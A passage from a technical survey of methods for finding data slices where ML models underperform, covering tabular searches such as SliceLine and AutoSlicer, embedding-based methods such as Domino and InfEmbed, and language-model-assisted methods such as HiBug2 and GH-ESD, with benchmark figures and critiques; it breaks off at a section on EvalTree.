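Retraining a model or adding data changes the model's errors, so a team has to repeat the search. Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, in *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, reuse results from the previous search to rule out more slices. When they added 12 rows to a dataset, the new search was 1.7 to about 4 times as fast as starting again and was guaranteed to give the same results. An approximate version was up to 34 times as fast and gave the same results in their tests, but without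 that guarantee.

### AutoSlicer

Slice Finder and SliceLine work only with measures that are averages over examples, such as error rate or log loss. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) also works with measures such as AUC and F1, and can compare two versions of a model on each slice. It spreads the work over many machines. To test whether a difference is due to chance, it resamples the test data 20 times and measures how much each slice's score varies.

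This test makes pruning harder, because statistical significance does not shrink steadily as conditions are added. A model may do badly on young women and well on older women, so that women as a whole look normal. AutoSlicer therefore offers a priority search that first extends the slices with the lowest p-values, in the expectation that they are the most likely to contain weak slices. The researchers compared it with a batch search, which tests every slice of up to three conditions, and an iterative search, which goes level by level and skips subsets of slices that it has already reported:

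| Test data | Search | Slices tested | Weak slices reported | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 3,621 records | Batch | 30,000 | 317 | 47 hours |
| | Iterative | 23,499 | 327 | 25 hours |
| | Priority | 15,114 | 302 | 15 hours |
| Census, 3,918 records | Batch | 63,861 | 303 | 114 hours |
| | Iterative | 29,079 | 316 | 59 hours |
| | Priority | 30,308 | 374 | 14 hours |
| Traffic stops, 72,398 records | Priority | 10,157 | 146 | 372 hours |

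On the traffic data, the batch and iterative searches had not finished after eight hours. Priority search clearly saves time, but it is unclear how many of the reported slices are real weaknesses. AutoSlicer tests each slice at the 1% level without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 30,000 slices could produce up to about 300 false alarms even if the model had no weak slices, and the batch search on the electricity data reported 317 weak slices.

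By default, AutoSlicer also accepts slices with a single record. If the model gets that record wrong, the slice's accuracy is 0% in every resample that includes it, so its accuracy doesn't vary and the slice looks highly significant. Raising the minimum support to 50 would prevent this. On the electricity data, it also cut the number of slices to explore by 58%.

### Newer searches

Several programs since 2025 address particular weaknesses of these searches. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for slices with a low AUC and calculates limits on how low the AUC of any smaller slice could be. With these limits, one search of a large census dataset took 12 minutes instead of 20 hours, but the gain depended heavily on the settings, and some searches became slower.

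Their experiments also show how much the ranking rule matters. When they ranked slices of that dataset by AUC alone, the top five contained 25 people on average, and only one passed a significance test on separate data. They then gave more weight to large slices with a balanced mix of classes, and penalised slices on which the model did no worse than on a simpler version of the same slice. With these changes, the top five averaged 6,753 people, and 99 of the top 100 slices passed.

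In another test, Siegl and colleagues planted a severe weakness by reversing the model's scores for 54 people, which lowered the AUC for this group from 0.90 to 0.10. The search with the improved ranking listed slices that closely matched the group first. Searches that ranked slices by AUC alone, or by either of two other measures of ranking quality, did not find the group. A program can therefore miss even an extreme failure if its measure ranks other kinds of slices higher.

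Divisi, by Sivaraman and colleagues, is designed for tables with very many features. It picks a sample of rows, 100 by default, and considers only slices that contain at least one of them. A slice with 5% of the data has a 99% chance of including a sampled row, however large the dataset is, but a slice with 1% has only a 63% chance. Starting from each sampled row, Divisi adds conditions to the most promising slices and drops the rest. On 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features, it was up to 100 times as fast as a lattice search. However, it can miss slices that an exact search would find.

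Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, question combining size and severity in one score, because the choice of weight affects which slices the user sees in a way that is easy to overlook. They propose searching for the most unusual group of at least a given size, and repeating the search for several sizes. Their program divides the data into small, uniform groups and then combines some of them. On 19 datasets at five minimum sizes, it found the most unusual group in 78 of 95 comparisons with four other methods.

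The method was designed to find unusual values of any quantity, and Yang and colleagues did not test it on model errors. It could be applied to them, and unlike the other programs, it can find slices whose conditions are joined by "or", such as "cyclists at night or pedestrians in rain". However, such a slice may combine two unrelated faults that need different repairs.

### Long lists of conditions

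Slices with many conditions are hard to act on. One slice from Slice Finder's decision tree contained 101 people who were not married, had capital gains below $7,298, were at least 28, worked fewer than 44 hours a week, and met two conditions on education. A team would struggle to collect more data for such a group and would not know which conditions mattered.

Often some of the conditions that define a slice contribute little to its difference from the average. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) lists the groups of law students whose first-year grades were furthest above average. The top three all consisted of white students with high admission-test scores and high undergraduate grades. One of these groups was limited to women and another to men, but their grades differed from the average by nearly the same amount (0.41 and 0.40).

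Divisi has an optional score that helps identify unnecessary conditions. It divides a slice's error rate by the highest error rate of any slice defined by only some of its conditions. A result well above 1 means the full combination matters. In the test by Repantis and colleagues with linked tables, SliceLine's slice with a 95% error rate added one condition to its slice with an 88% error rate. Divisi's score for the longer description would therefore be at most 95/88, or 1.08. The shorter description has almost as high an error rate and covers more questions.

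### Conditions and causes

A condition that marks a weak slice need not cause the errors. Slice Finder's first result on the census data was married people, probably because their incomes are more evenly split around $50,000. If a model predicts the same probability for everyone in a group, equal to the share who earn more than that, its log loss is 0.20 when the share is 5% and 0.69 when it is 45%. The second group would look weak even if the model used all the available information equally well for both, and more records of married people might not help.

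A condition can also be correlated with the cause of the errors without being the cause. If one hospital has older scanners and older patients, a search may report "age over 70" when the scanner is causing the errors. A team can check this by comparing older and younger patients scanned on the same machine. If the team can change the inputs, it can test the cause more directly by altering one property and keeping everything else the same, for example by asking a language model the same question with and without distracting rows in the table.

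All these programs can search only recorded features. The public X-ray dataset had no column for chest drains, so none of the programs could have found that untreated patients were the weak slice. They might have found a recorded feature that often goes with a drain, but the slice it defined would only partly match the real one. Dividing numbers into ranges can also obscure a weakness. If a model fails on people aged 27 to 33, a search that uses ten-year ranges will find a milder problem in two of the ranges.

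Images can be searched the same way if they come with records of what they show. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to such records, and gives the example of a slice of men who are more than 90% hidden from view. The search can find this slice only if someone has chosen to record gender and visibility.

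## Finding weak slices in images and text without recorded features

When nobody has recorded what an image or text contains, a program has no columns to search. Most slice discovery methods for such data turn each input into an embedding, group the embeddings taking the model's errors into account, and then describe what the members of each weak group have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' search for untreated pneumothoraces was an early example.

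### What each step can get wrong

The embedding may leave out the property that defines a weak slice. An embedding from the model under test mostly contains what that model uses for its task. If a model recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, its embeddings may contain little information about the birds. An embedding from a network trained on many kinds of images contains more, but it may miss details that matter only in a specialised field such as radiology.

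The grouping step can miss a small weak slice, split it up or mix it with easy examples. It can also rely too heavily on the model's errors. If it groups inputs because the model got them wrong, the group will have a high error rate even if its members have nothing else in common. The group is a real weak slice only if the model also does badly on new inputs that fit the group's description.

That description can also be wrong, because the pattern people see in a group may be just as common in the rest of the dataset. For example, if 80% of the pictures in both the group and the whole dataset were taken outdoors, the outdoor setting doesn't distinguish the group.

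### GEORGE: clusters within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary model, reduces the dimensions of the model's embeddings and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering tended to miss small groups, which are often the weak ones, so GEORGE also looks for smaller clusters inside the large ones and discards those that seem spurious.

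The method relies on the fact that a model computes its answer from the embedding. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same mix of embeddings, the model would do equally well on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means their embeddings differ to some extent, but they may not form neat clusters.

To test the clusters, Sohoni and colleagues compared them with known weak groups. Precision here is the share of a cluster that belongs to the weak group, and recall is the share of the group that the cluster contains:

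| Weak group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, embeddings from another network | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The clusters contained most of each weak group but also many other images. Among 1,000 photographs of blond people, 60 would show men. The cluster in the third row would contain about 53 of those 60, along with more than 300 photographs of women. A large general-purpose image network called BiT separated the men from the women much better.

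GEORGE then retrains the model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Accuracy on blond men rose from 40.3% to 53.7% with the model's own embeddings and to 87.3% with BiT's, close to the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true groups. But on the other datasets the model's own embeddings worked better, so a team without group labels would find it hard to tell which to use.

GEORGE's most useful discovery was in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the photographs of benign lesions included a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated these images from the rest, and in 70% of runs it also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patch images and 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to lesions that had needed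 a biopsy. Retraining did not improve these results, but they are still useful because a clinic that set its alarm threshold by the overall AUC would miss more cancers than expected among the difficult cases.

### Spotlight: a window that moves toward high loss

GEORGE divides all the data into clusters, and each cluster stays within one class. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search only for regions where the model's loss is high, whatever the class. Their method places a soft-edged window over the embeddings and gives each example the weight

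*k*<sub>i</sub> = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

where the distance is from the example's embedding to the window's centre and τ controls the window's width. The method moves and resizes the window to maximise the weighted average loss:

Σ *k*<sub>i</sub> × ℓ<sub>i</sub> / Σ *k*<sub>i</sub>, with Σ *k*<sub>i</sub> at least *S*

With τ = 0.25, examples at distances of 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 1, 0.75 and 0. If their losses are 2, 1 and 5, the weighted average is (2 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 1.6. The third example has the highest loss but has no effect on the average because it lies at the window's edge.

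The minimum total weight, *S*, stops the window from shrinking onto a single bad example. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the data and chose 2% for images and 5% for other data, because the smallest windows showed no common theme and the largest were too broad. To find further slices, the method reduces the losses of examples already covered and searches again.

For a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the first five windows mostly contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method used no labels for these properties. The photographs with the highest individual losses had no clear theme.

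The results were less clear on chest X-rays. Two windows contained images with a letter "R" at the side or very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to see in the images with the highest losses. The researchers had no expertise in radiology and could not tell whether the other windows had a medical theme. They also warn that the method can reveal a weakness but cannot prove a model has none.

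### Domino: embeddings, labels and predictions together

A high loss does not show what kind of mistake the model made. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group examples by the correct label and the model's prediction as well as the embedding. Their method, Domino, fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Each group has a typical region of embeddings, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions. The method adjusts the groups to maximise the log-likelihood:

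Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> *P*(*j*) × *P*(*z*<sub>i</sub> | *j*) × *P*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *j*)<sup>γ</sup> × *P*(*ŷ*<sub>i</sub> | *j*)<sup>γ</sup>

*P*(*j*) is the share of the data in group *j*. For example *i*, *z*<sub>i</sub> is the embedding, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct label and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the model's prediction. The error weight γ sets how much the label and prediction matter relative to the embedding.

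Suppose the model has missed a cyclist in a photograph whose embedding fits group A ten times as well as group B. The groups are equally large. In A, 50% of the images show cyclists, and the model predicts "no cyclist" for 50% of all images in the group. In B, both shares are 90%. The ratio of A's probability to B's is then 10 × (0.25/0.81)<sup>γ</sup>. With γ = 0, Domino ignores errors and gives A a probability of 91%. With γ = 1, A gets 76%. With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, B gets almost 100%. The researchers advise users to lower γ if the slices seem incoherent and to raise it if the model does well on them.

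Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. This rule fails to pick out a group that is half missed cyclists and half false alarms, because the two mixes are identical even though every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each group with examples that nearly all have the same label and the same prediction.

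To name a slice, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place images and text in the same embedding space. Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. Without the subtraction, a slice of unusual birds would probably be closest to the word "bird". Domino then searches a prepared list of phrases and returns the one that best matches the result. For one set of images, the list consisted of "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. Domino always returns a phrase, even if the slice has no common theme.

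### Domino's test with planted weaknesses

Eyuboglu and colleagues also built the first large test of such methods. They altered training data to plant weaknesses and trained a model on each altered dataset, which produced 1,235 settings. Of these, 984 used everyday images, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity. There were three kinds of planted slice:

- In 202 settings, the slice was rare, making up 1% to 10% of its class.
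- In 706 settings, the label was correlated with another property, as pneumothorax is with chest drains, and the slice contained the exceptions.
- In 327 settings, the slice had wrong labels for 1% to 30% of its examples.

The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and wrongly labelled slices of everyday images, its average precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method.

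On correlation slices of everyday images, Domino did worse than a baseline that sorted examples by label and prediction. This makes sense because if a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, the cases it misses will mostly be those without a drain. Anyone with a labelled test set can sort errors this way before trying a more complicated method.

The benefit of CLIP was also mixed. On everyday images, it gave better results than BiT when the researchers simulated the model's predictions, but not when they used real trained models. Both did nearly 15 points better than the trained model's own embeddings, though the gap was much smaller on correlation slices. CLIP's clearer advantage is that it lets Domino name the slices. The researchers tested this only on everyday images, and Domino's first choice of name was usually wrong. It matched the planted slice's name or a synonym for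 35% of rare slices (the only one of these figures in the paper's abstract), 41% of correlation slices and 39% of wrongly labelled ones.

As in Slice Finder's test, a method can also score lower for finding a real weakness that nobody planted. Some of the planted weaknesses are not real, either. Eyuboglu and colleagues meant to keep only slices on which accuracy was at least ten points lower than elsewhere, but *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* checked the 886 publicly available settings and found that the models did better than average on a number of the planted slices.

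### InfEmbed: errors with the same cause

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, argue that the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". They look for the reason in the training data. The influence of a training example on a test example is roughly how much the test example's loss would change if the model had been trained without the training example. They treat two errors as having the same reason if the same training examples influenced them in similar ways.

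A full list of influences would have one number for every training example. The method, InfEmbed, compresses each list to about 100 numbers and groups the results with k-means. In a simplified version that uses only the model's last layer, the similarity between two test examples is

[(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′)] × (*x* · *x*′)

where *x* is an example's embedding, *y* contains a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *p* contains the model's probabilities. Take a missed cyclist to whom the model gave a probability of 10%. The first part of the formula compares it with other images as follows:

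| Other image | Probability of a cyclist | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another missed cyclist | 20% | 1.44 |
| A cyclist the model recognised | 95% | 0.09 |
| A false alarm | 90% | −1.62 |

If the two missed cyclists have similar embeddings, they will tend to end up in the same group and the false alarm in another. InfEmbed therefore separates different kinds of error without a setting like Domino's γ.

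InfEmbed can also list a slice's "opponents", the training examples that did most to raise its loss. In a test with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one slice consisted mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. All the opponents shown contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In another test, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray of one age group. InfEmbed found the resulting weak slice in all three cases, and about 80% of the slice's opponents were altered images.

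A person still has to work out which feature of the opponents caused the errors. InfEmbed also needs the training data and access to the model's internals, while Domino needs only the model's predictions. On SpotCheck, a test with artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses and another method, PlaneSpot, found 85%. However, 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

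### Manifold compactness

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a way to measure coherence without knowing the right slices in advance. It links every example to the ten others with the most similar embeddings. The compactness of a slice is the average number of these links, per member, that lead to another member:

compactness = (1/|*S*|) × Σ *q*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *q*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if example *j* is among the ten nearest neighbours of example *i*, and the sum covers all pairs in the slice. The score is at most 10. The whole dataset always scores 10, because it contains all of each example's nearest neighbours, so the measure can compare only slices of the same size. The paper's comparisons therefore use a fixed slice size.

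Their search method, MCSD, gives each example a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> × ℓ<sub>i</sub> + λ × Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> × *w*<sub>j</sub> × *q*<sub>ij</sub>

with a limit on the total weight. The first sum favours high losses and the second favours compactness. With λ = 1, the value on Domino's benchmark, an image with a loss of 3 and one link to the slice adds 4 to the total. A correctly classified image with a loss of 0.1 and eight links adds 8.1, so the method would rather include that one. The slices are therefore easier to recognise but not always the weakest. Among blond people in CelebA, MCSD's slice had an accuracy of 33.8% and the sampled images all showed men. Spotlight's slice had an accuracy of 26.3% but was less compact.

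MCSD and InfEmbed have both outperformed Domino on its own benchmark. These are the precision-at-10 scores for everyday images, as percentages:

| Comparison | Method | Rare | Correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Domino | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| | InfEmbed | 65 | 55 | 67 |
| *Manifold Compactness* | Spotlight | 29 | 32 | 43 |
| | Domino | 53 | 36 | 52 |
| | MCSD | 61 | 47 | 61 |

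Domino's scores differ by 8 to 13 points between the two comparisons, about as much as its gap to MCSD. One likely reason is that the second comparison used only the public settings and only the weakest planted slice in each. So InfEmbed's higher scores are not evidence that it is better than MCSD. Each new method's lead over Domino is more trustworthy, because each comparison used the same test for both methods.

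MCSD uses losses instead of class predictions, so it can also examine object detectors. On driving images, it found slices of pedestrians and traffic lights at night. Its results on chest X-rays were harder to use. For ill patients, the sampled images all showed the chest from the front. That is the usual view, so the description fits far more X-rays than those in the slice and is unlikely to explain the errors.

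### CB-SLICE: errors grouped by readable concepts

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that a description from CLIP may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the examples that such a model gets wrong and works in three steps:

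1. It changes each predicted concept and measures how much the model's answer changes, then keeps the concepts with the largest effect.
2. It groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, favouring groups whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts.
3. It describes each group by the concepts that would most affect membership if they changed.

The researchers compared it with older methods on four datasets, each with two planted weak groups. MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to add two handwritten digits. With concept models trained in two stages, precision-at-10 was:

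| Dataset | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

Konforti and colleagues also measured how much of the entire matched slice belonged to the planted group. For Domino on Waterbirds, the planted group made up 72% of the top ten but only 17% of the full slice. For CB-SLICE, it made up 70% of the full slice. The top ten can thus show a person what a slice is about even when the full slice is too mixed to measure the model's accuracy on that group.

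CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It groups only errors, and weak groups make up a larger share of the errors than of the whole dataset. It also had labels for the properties that defined the planted groups, including the background in Waterbirds and a "red" label in MNIST-Sum. With such labels, a team could search for weak slices with a program such as SliceLine, which the comparison did not include.

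The explanations may be more valuable than the scores. In one slice, the model labelled landbirds as waterbirds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. Background alone could not explain these errors, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In other slices, the model detected every listed concept but still gave the wrong label, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. More examples of the combination might fix such a slice, while errors in predicted size may call for better concept labels or different images. By contrast, when the researchers gave Domino's naming step a slice of women whom the model had classified as men, it returned "man" as the explanation, which only restates the wrong label.

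### Text

Researchers developed most of these methods for images, but several also work on text. D'Eon and colleagues used Spotlight to examine a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first window contained reviews in Spanish. The model was trained only on English and consistently classified them as negative. The reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as complaints about wasted money with four- or five-star ratings, so looking only at the worst errors would have missed the language problem. Themes were harder to see in reviews than in pictures, so d'Eon and colleagues listed the words that were unusually frequent in each window.

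InfEmbed examined a model that sorts news stories into four topics. It found nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3%, which contained more than 90% of the model's 475 errors. One consisted of 45 business stories that the model had classified as "world", perhaps because many named a country. The 0% accuracy on this slice does not mean that the model always fails on business stories that name a country, because InfEmbed uses the correct labels to form its groups and can leave out similar stories that the model got right. To measure the weakness, a team would have to write a slicing function for these stories and run it on new data. Another slice contained 139 stories about technology companies, most of them labelled "science/technology" but classified by the model as "business". Many of these labels may be wrong.

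In a dataset of online comments, MCSD found a slice of toxic comments on which the model's accuracy was 25%, compared with 61% for all toxic comments. Most comments in the slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups, which suggests that the model treated such attitudes as a sign that a comment was harmless. Edisa, a method designed specifically for text classifiers, also looks for coherent groups with many errors. A benchmark published with it then combines these groups under human-readable concepts.

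### Three meanings of coherence

Researchers agree that a discovered slice should be coherent but disagree about what this means. Domino's benchmark tests whether a slice matches a property that someone has already recorded. This makes it hard for developers to choose a definition that flatters their method, but recorded labels are expensive, and a method can score worse for finding something better. On the skin photographs, GEORGE often split the benign images without a coloured patch into lesions that needed a biopsy and lesions that did not, a distinction that matters more to a doctor. Its best cluster contained only 59% of these images, which looks like a partial failure when judged by the recorded label.

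Manifold compactness measures a slice's coherence by how similar its examples are, which requires no labels. However, similarity depends on the network that produces the embeddings, and errors in a slice of similar images may have several causes. For example, in a compact group of night photographs, some cyclists may be invisible and others wrongly labelled. MCSD also maximises compactness directly, so its high compactness scores are weaker evidence than its precision on the planted slices.

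InfEmbed defines a slice as coherent if its errors have the same cause. The snakes and clocks meet this definition even though they don't look alike, and few people would think to write a slicing function that captured both. Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed's slices were more coherent than Domino's in 1,219 of the 1,235 settings, but they measure coherence by the same quantity that InfEmbed minimises.

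The most useful definition of a slice depends on the planned repair. A team collecting more data needs a property that people can recognise in new examples, while a team correcting bad training labels needs to know which training examples caused the errors, even if the affected inputs look nothing alike. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether particular examples belong to a slice, and the method uses the answers to refine the slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) checks whether errors become more common as inputs fit a description more closely, for example as street scenes get darker. It questions the need for a strict boundary because noisy data can easily change which examples fall inside it.

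## Using language models to propose and check slices

Domino and similar methods group inputs first and look for a description afterwards, so the description may not fit the group. Many newer methods start with the description. A language model proposes properties that might cause errors, such as a bicycle being partly hidden by a person, and a second model marks the images or texts that have each property. Ordinary statistics then show whether the tested model does worse on the marked inputs.

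Slice discovery can give a team questions that nobody on the team had to think of. A question such as "Is the bicycle partly hidden by a person?" becomes a slicing function when the team puts it to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text.

### HiBug2: tags for every image

*HiBug2* describes a method with four steps:

1. GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It finds some by comparing pairs of images from the dataset, and others by considering what makes the task hard, such as features that make two kinds of bear look alike.
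2. GPT lists possible values, called tags, for each attribute and extends the list after seeing a sample of the images.
3. GPT gives every image one tag per attribute.
4. A search program goes through combinations of tags and drops those with fewer than ten images. It also drops a slice if the model does better on it than on a simpler version of the same slice.

For combinations of four tags, the search was about 510 times as fast as checking every possibility. Most of the time goes into tagging, which takes about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 requests running at once. A team has to tag each dataset only once, because the tags don't depend on the model being tested.

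The researchers looked for combinations of three tags on which a model scored at least 0.2 below its overall score. They found 384 to 1,086 such slices for each of three bear classifiers, and 2,014 to 4,808 for each of four detectors of cars and pedestrians. Some of the slices were informative. For example, the classifier BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

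The counts are a poor guide to the number of faults, because many of the slices overlap and some are probably due to chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time everywhere, a slice of ten images will score at least 20 points lower about 5% of the time. HiBug2 has no significance test to remove such slices.

The researchers also compared the tenth of slices on which each model performed worst. These slices overlapped by an average of 86% among the detectors but only 31% among the classifiers. The researchers suggest that detectors share difficulties that come from the task itself, while a classifier's failures depend more on its training data. Even so, targeted data helped one of the detectors in the repair experiments described earlier. In each of the three tasks in those experiments, data chosen by HiBug2 led to scores 0.7 to 1 point higher than data chosen by its predecessor, HiBug.

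HiBug2 can also suggest weak slices that the validation set doesn't contain. It replaces one tag in a known weak slice with a similar tag, or prompts GPT for tag combinations that are likely to be hard. Performance on the suggested slices was 7.6% to 64.6% below the overall level, depending on the task and the method.

### LADDER: hypotheses from captions and reports

HiBug2 asks a language model what might go wrong. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, first gather evidence from the classifier's own embeddings. For each class, their method works as follows:

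1. It translates the classifier's embeddings into the space of a network such as CLIP, where images and sentences can be compared.
2. It subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. The result points towards whatever the correct images have and the others lack.
3. It retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or radiology reports.
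4. A language model reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes properties the classifier may rely on. It also writes several test sentences for each property.
5. The method marks an image as lacking the property if its embedding is not similar enough to the test sentences. It reports a weak slice if the error rate on those images is at least 10% above that of the class.

On the CXR-14 X-rays, the retrieved sentences for pneumothorax mentioned chest tubes, and the language model suggested that the classifier was using the tubes as a shortcut. The classifier recognised about 98% of the pneumothorax cases marked as having a tube and 31% of the others. LADDER could find this, unlike a table search, because radiologists at another hospital had mentioned tubes in their reports.

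The method looks for helpful features that are missing, so it suits shortcuts of this kind better than it suits features that cause errors when present, such as a person standing in front of a bicycle.

To repair the classifier, Ghosh and colleagues retrain its last layer once for each proposed property, using a dataset balanced according to the marks. For each new image, they use the version for the property that matches the image best. The worst group's accuracy was:

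| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining with known groups | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Mammograms (RSNA) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Mammograms (VinDr) | 45.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

The gains on medical images are more impressive, since LADDER had no group labels. The lead on the first two datasets is less certain. *GH-ESD* reports that LADDER's published code averaged 89.6% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA over ten runs with different random seeds.

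The starting figure for chest X-rays is also puzzling. The classifier's accuracy on the worst group, pneumothorax patients without a tube, is 60.3%, about twice the earlier 31%. This may be because the 31% is based on LADDER's marks and the 60.3% on recorded labels.

### GH-ESD: individual objects and degrees of membership

A detector may miss one of ten cars in a street image. A method that labels the whole image as an error mixes the nine detected cars with the missed one. *GH-ESD*, which researchers at Apple first posted in December 2025 under the name SliceLens, examines each object or wrongly detected region separately. It works for detection and for segmentation, in which a model outlines each object.

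A language model first lists reasons why the task might be hard. A vision-language model describes regions in a sample of images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. These hypotheses can express relations that separate tags cannot, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck.

The vision-language model then judges how well each region fits each hypothesis. Instead of recording a plain yes or no, GH-ESD uses the raw scores that the model gives to the two answers:

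matching score = *e*<sup>yes</sup> / (*e*<sup>yes</sup> + *e*<sup>no</sup>)

If "yes" has a raw score of 2 and "no" a raw score of 0, the matching score is 0.88.

To test a hypothesis, the method takes the regions with scores above 0.5 and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It fits a straight line within a sliding window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

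Picking the steepest line makes this test easy to pass by chance, especially if a window can hold as few as five regions. Suppose five regions have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector gets only the last two wrong. The slope is 30, far above the threshold. The test can also overlook a real weakness. If a detector misses 80% of partly hidden bicycles whether their score is 0.6 or 0.99, there is no upward trend, even if the detector misses only 10% of other bicycles. An alternative version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation did about equally well (an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77) and remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so it seems safer.

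The Apple team built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 weak slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. In this table of precision for detection, HiBug2 uses the same language model as GH-ESD, and FACTS is an older method based on embeddings:

| Highest-ranked members checked | FACTS | HiBug | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
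|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD's precision-at-10 on segmentation was 0.81, although it found no members of one slice, surfboards on land. The test is cleaner than real use because the team replaced the models' predictions with correct answers everywhere outside the defined slices, which left no other errors for a method to pick up.

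GH-ESD also produced only 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. About 74% of the hypotheses matched one of the defined slices, compared with 36% of the combinations. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written GH-ESD's hypotheses, also judged the matches, so it may have favoured wording like its own.

In a repair experiment, the team used group DRO to give more weight to the slice of bicycles partly hidden by a person. The detector's average precision on all bicycles, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary training on the same bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

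The slice may not account for all of this difference. The group DRO run used a learning rate five times that of the ordinary run. Its step size for adjusting group weights was so small (0.00001) that a constant difference in loss of 1 between two groups would have changed their relative weights by only about 2% over the roughly 2,000 training steps. Any benefit from the weighting therefore came mostly from giving the groups equal weight at the start.

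### Slices set by operating conditions

Sometimes safety requirements determine which slices to test. Engineers who build a self-driving car list the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as types of road, weather and light. This list is called the operational design domain, and a safety argument has to cover all of it.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses SliceLine to search for weak slices defined by properties that experts list in advance. A pretrained model labels each image for these properties, and the method accounts for labeling mistakes. A language model that proposes its own properties might find an unexpected weakness but leave out rain. If rain is on a fixed list, the team can get a score for it even if the vision model does well on rainy images, and can see whether there are too few of those images to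 tell.

### Slicing benchmarks by skill

With language models, the property that matters is often what a question requires, which may not be obvious from its wording. *EvalTree* presents a method that sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills:

1. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill needed.
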